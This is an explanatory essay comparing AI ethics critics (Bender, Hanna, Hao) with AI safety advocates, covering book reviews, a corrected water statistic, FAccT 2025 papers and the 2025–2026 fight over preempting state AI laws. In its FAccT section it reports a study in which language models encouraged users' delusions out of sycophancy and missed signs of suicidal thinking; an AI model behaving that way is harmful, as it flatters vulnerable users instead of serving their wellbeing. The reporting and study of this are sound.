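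The two authors also reject the term "AI". It covers ChatGPT, TikTok's recommendations and software that decides who gets welfare benefits. Bender says the term has helped people raise money since John McCarthy coined it in 1955. They prefer to talk about automation and ask what someone is automating, who built the tool and how they tested it. This habit is useful even for readers who think LLMs are intelligent. An employer who says "the AI rejected you" leaves out the vendor that trained the hiring model and the manager who chose to rely on it.

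Bender and Hanna define hype, in a passage quoted in HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that you must buy early or miss out on. Companies that sell models and chips profit from it directly, while managers get an excuse for layoffs and governments get a reason to replace teachers or doctors with something cheaper. Bender and Hanna's main workplace example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Writers feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a person the lower rate for rewriting it, however much work the draft needed. Bender and Hanna therefore expect AI to make most jobs worse rather than eliminate them.

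They extend the distraction argument to AI safety. "Boosters" believe AI will solve humanity's problems and "doomers" believe it may kill everyone, but Bender told KQED that both groups hold that AI is a real thing, imminent and inevitable. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Hanna added that the two groups are often the same people, and gave as an example *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Hanna wrongly said that its lead author works at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

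A larger weakness of the comparison is that people who share a premise can want opposite things. Many safety advocates want companies to slow down or stop, and the open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training, which boosters did not want. As Hanna says, some people who warn of catastrophe do build the technology. That is a reason to question their motives, but it doesn't weaken their evidence.

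Bender and Hanna want laws that require transparency, protect personal data and let people contest automated decisions quickly. In GeekWire, Hanna also recommends union contracts, such as those of the Writers Guild and National Nurses United, that give workers a say over whether employers use AI tools. Individuals can practise "strategic refusal" (declining to use the products or give them data) and make fun of inflated claims. Both accept some automation. Bender thinks automatic transcription can be reasonable because the user can check it against the recording, but she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT.

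### Hao's comparison with empires

Hao argues that the leading AI companies, and OpenAI above all, resemble colonial empires. They take other people's resources, such as artists' work and online posts, and depend on poorly paid labour in poorer countries. They employ so many AI researchers that they influence what the public can learn about the technology. They also present their work as a mission for humanity, which they must complete before a worse empire does.

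*The AI Con* is mostly a polemic built on cases that others had reported, and Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* (2025) warned that the book sometimes risks becoming "an undigested series of anecdotes". Hao gathered much of her evidence herself, from about 300 interviews as well as internal messages and documents. She had reported from OpenAI's offices for *MIT Technology Review* before ChatGPT existed. Her account covers the board's dismissal and reinstatement of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and shows how seriously OpenAI's leaders took their own predictions. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, worried aloud that someone might cut off his hand to get past a palm scanner and steal the technology, a scene that opens Australian Book Review's *AI will kill us/save us* (2025). The anecdote fits badly with *The AI Con* because it suggests that Sutskever probably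 believed his own claims about the technology.

Hao went to Kenya, where workers employed by a contractor read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Many earned less than two dollars an hour, and some described lasting psychological harm. She also visited communities in Chile and Uruguay that opposed data centres.

Hao concedes that the companies do not use the open violence of the old empires. That is a large difference, because colonies could not refuse their governors the way a state can refuse a data centre. The comparison works better as a description of who decides and who bears the harm. Its strength depends on her cases, and one of the most striking contained a serious error.

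### The water figure

Hao wrote in her chapter on data centres that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, noticed that this could not be right. Effective altruists try to find ways to do the most good with limited money, and many support AI safety work. Bender and Hanna include the movement among the "unseemly ideologies" behind fear of AI.

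Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, divided the town's supposed consumption by its population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than anyone needs to drink. Hao replied, investigated with a Chilean colleague and publicly acknowledged the mistake in November 2025. Hao (2025) explains that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the figure for the town's consumption 1,000 times too low.

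The corrected calculation compares the 169 litres per second in Google's filing, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, with the about 5.10 billion litres that residents used in 2019. The ratio is 1.045 instead of 1,045, and the corrected sentence states that the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

Masley thinks even this is too high, because 169 litres per second was the most Google could draw. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used about a fifth of it, so he estimated the Chilean centre's normal use at 3.8 million litres a day, about 22% of the town's consumption. (He made a small error of his own, giving the annual total as 1.77 billion litres instead of 1.39 billion, but this hardly changes the conclusion.) Hao declined to apply a discount because researchers do not agree on one and because companies can later ask for more water, as Amazon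 did when it asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, for 48% more at three existing data centres. "Could use" is accurate, but the sentence would be more informative if it said that the figure was a legal maximum.

Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she relied on gave that range for withdrawals, most of which power stations return to the source. It put consumption, the water that evaporates, at about 9% of the total. Hao changed "consume" to "use."

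The unit error invalidated the book's most dramatic number, but people in Cerrillos still had reason to object to a building that might need as much water as a town, because Chile had been in drought for more than a decade. Undark (2025) reports that Google paused and then dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer. Experts told Undark that data centres are not a national water crisis in the United States but can be a serious problem in places already short of water. The introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) exaggerates the error, describing it as a thousandfold overestimate of "AI's water use" when the factor of 1,000 applied to one proposed building.

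### The claims against later results

In a favourable review, *The ouroboros of hype*, Walters (2025) points out that *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024. The book argued that what companies were developing as AI "does not work" for most people on earth, and that there was no solid evidence that the research was on a path to general intelligence. It also expressed doubt that AI would speed up science.

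In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. It is hard to call this a parlour trick. Readers may see more in a vague paragraph than is there, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on what they imagine about its author.

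Bender could still reply that the model understood nothing, and the proof does not settle that question. But if a system without understanding can disprove a conjecture that had stood for eighty years, a buyer can no longer infer from its lack of understanding what it cannot do. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, Bentham's Bulldog points out that Bender and Hanna describe how a model learns to predict text but leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for results such as solving a problem.

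AI agents have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which strongly supported Bender and Hanna. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A client would still reject most of the work, but nobody can reasonably call an agent useless when it matches a professional on two projects in five.

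The case against economic hype has held up better. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That is low for a technology that companies have bought for fear of being left behind, but the measure is crude, because a company counts the same whether AI raised its profit slightly or doubled it. In late 2025 Hanna thought the market looked like a bubble because OpenAI earned perhaps $10 billion a year while the industry spent hundreds of billions on data centres. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune, but The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Customers plainly want the product, but it is still uncertain whether they will ever pay enough to cover its cost.

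Many of the claims about harm do not depend on the claims about capability. New Scientist's reviewer, quoted on The AI Con's *Reviews* page, said many of the arguments about AI's effects on society are correct even if the systems are more powerful than the book suggests. Kenyan workers read the same descriptions of abuse however well the resulting filter works. Artists whose work trained an image generator without their consent have, if anything, a stronger grievance when the generator is good enough that they lose clients to it. The concentration of power that worries Hao also becomes more serious if the companies own something valuable.

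AI can replace writers and still produce worthless text if employers save more on wages than they lose on quality, which is roughly what Bender and Hanna say happens. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore wrong to object that it cannot do both. But if agents can match professionals on a growing share of projects, Bender and Hanna may be too optimistic in predicting that jobs will mostly get worse rather than disappear.

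Two of their positions are harder to defend. One is that chatbots have no reasonable use, and the other is that warnings about AI catastrophe are merely another kind of advertising. The second was easier to believe when the products did little. A critic can still argue that present harms deserve more money and attention, but now has to argue about priorities and probabilities because it is no longer possible to say that the technology is a fantasy.

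### FAccT in Athens

The eighth FAccT conference ran from 23 to 26 June 2025. The organizers received a record 812 papers, 12% more than the year before, and accepted 218, according to FAccT (2025). ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) put expected attendance at more than 500 and listed Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the sponsors, so several of the companies that Hao, Bender and Hanna criticize helped to pay for the meeting.

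Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave a keynote called "Are we winning yet?" The abstract, in FAccT's *Regulating AI*, describes AI governance as a contest full of "policy experiments" and "institutional improvisation", in which LLMs upset assumptions faster than institutions can adapt. Venkatasubramanian wanted the field to keep criticizing the institutions behind a system while giving them methods they can use. This was already difficult in practice, because OMB had dropped its explicit instruction to assess equity two months before the keynote. For a talk that September, Venkatasubramanian (2025) wrote in *Are we winning yet?* that AI policy priorities had shifted "almost 180 degrees" but that the lessons of the past decade still seemed relevant.

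Another keynote speaker, the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett, took a view closer to that of *The AI Con*. Crockett argued that predictions of superintelligent AI depend on a low opinion of people, because standard tests of cognition leave out much of what humans can do and favour what AI does well.

One of the three best papers, listed in FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards*, was "You Cannot Sound Like GPT" by Lepp and Smith. They examined almost 80,000 peer reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and found that reviewers criticized the clarity of writing more harshly when authors were at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. This gap changed little after late 2022, even though ChatGPT can polish anyone's English. Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 participants and found that some reviewers had started to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that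 the author was not a native English speaker. This helps explain why the gap persisted, though 14 interviews are too few to show how common the practice is.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how language models handle therapy, one of the social services that Bender and Hanna worry about. They drew up standards from therapy guides used by major medical institutions. They then gave models such as GPT-4o short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for instance, whether the model would be willing to work closely with them. The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. In another experiment, the researchers presented symptoms as a client might in therapy. Some models encouraged delusions, probably because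 of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Others missed signs of suicidal thinking. Larger and newer models did no better.

These models are now old, and later ones may do better on the same tests. Better scores would not answer Moore and colleagues' second argument, that a therapist needs a relationship with the client, which requires an identity and something at stake. Their experiments did not measure whether patients recover less well without that relationship, so this part of the case is still philosophical.

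Two other papers bear on the pass-rate ratios used in hiring. Imana and colleagues, who also won a best-paper award, studied Meta's system for reducing discrimination in who sees its advertisements. They found that such measures can make the service less useful to users and advertisers without giving anyone better access to opportunities. In the hiring model, for example, if the employer rejected eight of the 60 men it passed, the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81 and satisfy the four-fifths rule, but no additional woman would get through. Gerchick and colleagues received an honourable mention for showing the limits of the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. These audits rely on the same kind of ratio.

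### Travel, funding and AI safety at the conference

Papers for FAccT were due on 22 January, two days after Trump took office, so the record number of submissions does not show that American politics left the conference unaffected. By spring, some researchers in the United States, especially those on student visas, had become afraid to travel abroad. Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) organized an unofficial gathering in New York on 20 June and gave priority to people with accepted papers who could not go to Athens because of funding or travel problems. The programme included Gerchick and colleagues' study. One group discussed how to continue this research while federal grants were being cut and visas were becoming harder to get.

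Researchers in other fields had the same fears. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* describes an assistant professor from China who cancelled a trip to a conference in Finland because of the risk of being refused re-entry to the United States. The New York gathering is good evidence that some FAccT authors faced similar obstacles, but it doesn't show how many stayed at home.

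Safety research had a small place in the conference. The programme chairs wanted a "big tent", as FAccT (2024) put it, and broadened the list of topics. The call for papers, on FAccT's *Important Dates* page, invited "technical approaches to AI safety" and work on value alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. It excluded work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". A safety researcher could therefore submit an experiment on current models but would have had trouble with a paper about a future system escaping control.

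The therapy study overlaps with AI safety research, since safety researchers also study sycophancy. But none of the six honoured papers dealt with loss of control, and the only keynote about superintelligence was critical of the idea. In a post during the conference, the chairs acknowledged that there was "certainly more room for improvement" in the big tent and asked their successors to recruit from fields less well represented at FAccT.

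## Ethics and safety advocates against a ban on state AI laws

Safety research had only a small place at the Athens conference, but some safety groups were already campaigning alongside the AI ethics community in Washington. On 19 May 2025, a month before the conference, organizations from both communities signed a letter to Congress opposing the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Federal agencies were giving up disparate-impact cases, so state law mattered more to people treated unfairly by software like the hiring model.

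### What the moratorium would have stopped

House Republicans put the moratorium in H.R. 1, a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quotes the moratorium's main sentence, under which "no State or political subdivision may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but their officials could not have enforced them. Congress often replaces state rules with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, but the moratorium would have displaced state rules without creating a federal one.

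Colorado had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful "differential treatment or impact" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. An employer using the hiring model would have had to assess it every year, tell applicants about it and offer an appeal. The law had not yet taken effect, and the moratorium would have prevented Colorado from enforcing it.

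New York's legislature passed a very different law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applies to the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The version legislators passed required these companies to write plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The moratorium covered "models" as well as decision systems, so ethics and safety advocates each stood to lose a law they wanted.

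### From the House to the Senate vote

The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May. Senate Republicans planned to pass it by a simple majority under a special budget procedure. That procedure limits provisions that have little to do with the budget, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to choose between federal broadband money and their AI laws.

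At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a softer version of the ban. It would have lasted five years, offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure and exempted several kinds of law, including those on child safety. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents replied that a law written for AI burdens AI by design, and gave the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

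Blackburn abandoned the compromise on 30 June and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate agreed early on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed.

### Who signed which letter

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, is the first signer listed on the May letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee counted 140 organizations in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. They included the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded and where Alex Hanna works, and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. Two signers, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), belong at least loosely to the AI safety community, though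 both also campaign on child safety. Encode AI, which students founded, co-sponsored California's bill on frontier-model safety, and ARI lobbies for rules on advanced AI.

The signers warned that without state laws Americans would be more vulnerable to discrimination and exposed to "unpredictable safety risks". In one sentence they listed concerns ranging from rental prices and civil-rights violations to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expected to disagree about other parts of the budget bill but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They called the moratorium "total immunity", which was an overstatement because federal law would still have applied and the text contained some exemptions.

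The alliance looks different from one letter to the next:

| Letter | Civil rights and AI ethics | AI safety | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, to Congress | DAIR, Data & Society, Leadership Conference | Encode AI, ARI | Teachers', nurses' and musicians' unions, Greenpeace |
| June, to senators | Leadership Conference, ACLU, NAACP, Upturn | None | Service and communications workers' unions |
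| 30 June, to senators | Data & Society, NAACP | Encode AI, ARI, Future of Life Institute | Common Sense Media, parents' and anti-trafficking groups |
| 23 July, to Trump | DAIR, Data & Society, Leadership Conference | Encode AI | Many of the May signers |

In its own June letter, the Leadership Conference wrote about false arrests after facial-recognition errors, biased tenant screening and disabled people losing public benefits, but did not mention catastrophic risk. According to Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of media, Encode had helped lead 77 organizations' letter of 21 May, which focused on children.

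Encode and ARI also helped lead the letter of 30 June, which more than 130 groups signed. The signatories included the NAACP and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 call for a pause in training. The letter is about children, artists and families. It mentions neither discrimination nor catastrophe, the main concerns of the NAACP and the Future of Life Institute respectively. DAIR did not sign it, and none of these four lists includes both DAIR and the Future of Life Institute.

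The cooperation continued after the vote. In July, after reports that the White House was planning another attempt at a ban in its AI Action Plan, DAIR and Encode both signed Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), though ARI did not.

### How much the campaign achieved

Only two of the 140 organizations behind the May letter were safety groups, and most of the others were not ethics groups either. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so objections from their own side probably mattered more. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers from both parties. The conservative Heritage Foundation objected that Congress was overriding state laws with "no federal safeguards to replace them".

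Blackburn's withdrawal was the immediate cause of the defeat, and she said she withdrew to protect children, artists and conservatives from technology companies. That suggests child-safety groups and musicians had more influence than people worried about hiring software or loss of control over AI. But the child-safety and AI safety groups are hard to separate, because Encode and ARI helped organize the child-safety campaign. In *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, MacKenzie offered to put people in touch with "parent survivors" who opposed the moratorium. The AI safety groups may therefore have mattered more as organizers than as advocates of their own cause.

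ARI also collected 25,000 petitions with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. It cited a survey in which 81% of voters agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording includes the campaign's argument but not the other side's, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the two.

### The case for one national rule

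Supporters of preemption argue that AI products cross state borders and that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. In a November 2025 post, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Large companies can pay lawyers to track every state legislature, so differing state laws may hurt small companies more.

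The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion over the decade to 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). The savings would come from cheaper purchases and from tax revenue if AI raises productivity. The tax revenue depends on how much state laws would slow AI down, which is hard to predict when many of them are new.

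The argument for uniformity is strongest for frontier-model laws, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and one large state can effectively set the rules for everyone. The argument is weaker for hiring software, because employers already follow different employment laws in different states. In both cases it supports a federal standard, which the moratorium did not contain. Opponents also expected richer states to turn down their share of the $500 million and keep their laws, so the Cruz–Blackburn version might not have ended the patchwork of state laws.

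### The December order and Colorado's law

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Thirty-six attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*).

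Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure.

Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, writing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. He left out the word "unlawful", which comes just before that phrase in Colorado's definition. The employer in the example would not have to falsify anything to switch to the version of its model that ignores employment gaps and predicts performance equally well. Trump's worry makes more sense if a developer changes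 accurate scores to make two groups look alike.

The order also called for White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. According to DC Journal, the planned exceptions included child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI. Child-safety advocates had thus won a concession, but the ethics and safety communities had won none for discrimination or frontier safety.

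Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it when xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the new law narrower. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The old law required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the new one relies mainly on notices, explanations and review by a person.

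Under the new law, one of the 58 women whom the hiring model rejected would receive a plain-language explanation within 30 days. She could correct errors in her data and ask a person to reconsider the decision. But none of these rights would give her the pass rates for men and women, so she might never learn of the 0.70 ratio. 葉 (2026) explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that if someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the employer and the software's developer share liability according to fault. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act itself, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

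The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year because such a promise does not bind future officials. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. However, the state's draft rules kept the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan still treated it as the deadline on 20 November.

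### Preemption in Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would preempt state rules on developers' liability and shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). The ethics and safety groups faced a more serious test in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

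The draft offered safety advocates a federal safety rule, which they had long wanted, and might have divided them from the ethics community. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ARI worked with 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, on a letter against the preemption clause. According to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), they warned that the clause would block laws against developing AI "in a way that discriminates against workers or homebuyers". A year after the first campaign, ARI, a safety group, was therefore defending fairness laws even though it had a federal safety rule to gain by giving them up.

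In September, Senate negotiators discussed another package that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The administration's effort had also stalled in the courts by June (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

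Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard is still possible.

### Whether researchers also moved closer

Joint research takes much longer than signing a joint letter, and it usually requires some agreement about methods. Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, and 83.1% of the links joined people in the same community.

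The two groups overlap more than this figure suggests. Slightly more than half of the authors in the network had work that matched both sets of keywords, so the result depends on how one treats these authors.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, though their detailed results give this as a finding about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the community labels at random only lowered the figure to 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most networks of this kind, so the number is weak evidence that these two fields have unusually few people linking them. The claim of separation is better supported by another test, in which only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with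 21.5% under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what researchers write about the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and another ethics conference and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from laboratories' websites. In the revised version of the study, a language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. High or low scores on the two scales produce four modes of engagement:

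| Mode | Approach to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of it | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Both fields' concerns side by side, with the disagreements left alone | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Open discussion of disagreements and a search for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | An attempt to discredit it | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers that the model could read in full. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement is deliberate. A researcher proposing a better way to measure pass rates may have no reason to discuss loss of control. The rarer modes are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to attempt bridging.

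The labels are also uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the second round was not an independent check. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had labeled disengaged, so they could have missed some bridging among the rest.

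Neither study can show whether the campaign brought researchers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025, eight days after the Senate vote. Roytburg and Miller left out the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Researchers also finish most conference papers months before they appear.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh designed their four modes for research, but the modes also help describe the coalition. The May letter is an example of compartmentalized coexistence. Its signers listed discrimination and biological weapons together without discussing which deserves more money or attention. They did not need to, because the moratorium threatened laws against both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that this approach can help divided groups form broad coalitions. It does little to settle the underlying dispute. DAIR signed beside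 Encode in the same month that Hanna and Bender published a book dismissing fear of AI catastrophe as another form of hype.

ARI's work with state legislators in 2026 comes closer to critical bridging, because they argued that rules on how companies develop models also matter for discrimination, but it was another campaign against a bill. None of these letters contains a joint proposal for what an employer should do about the hiring model and what a developer should do about a dangerous model, which would be a stronger example.
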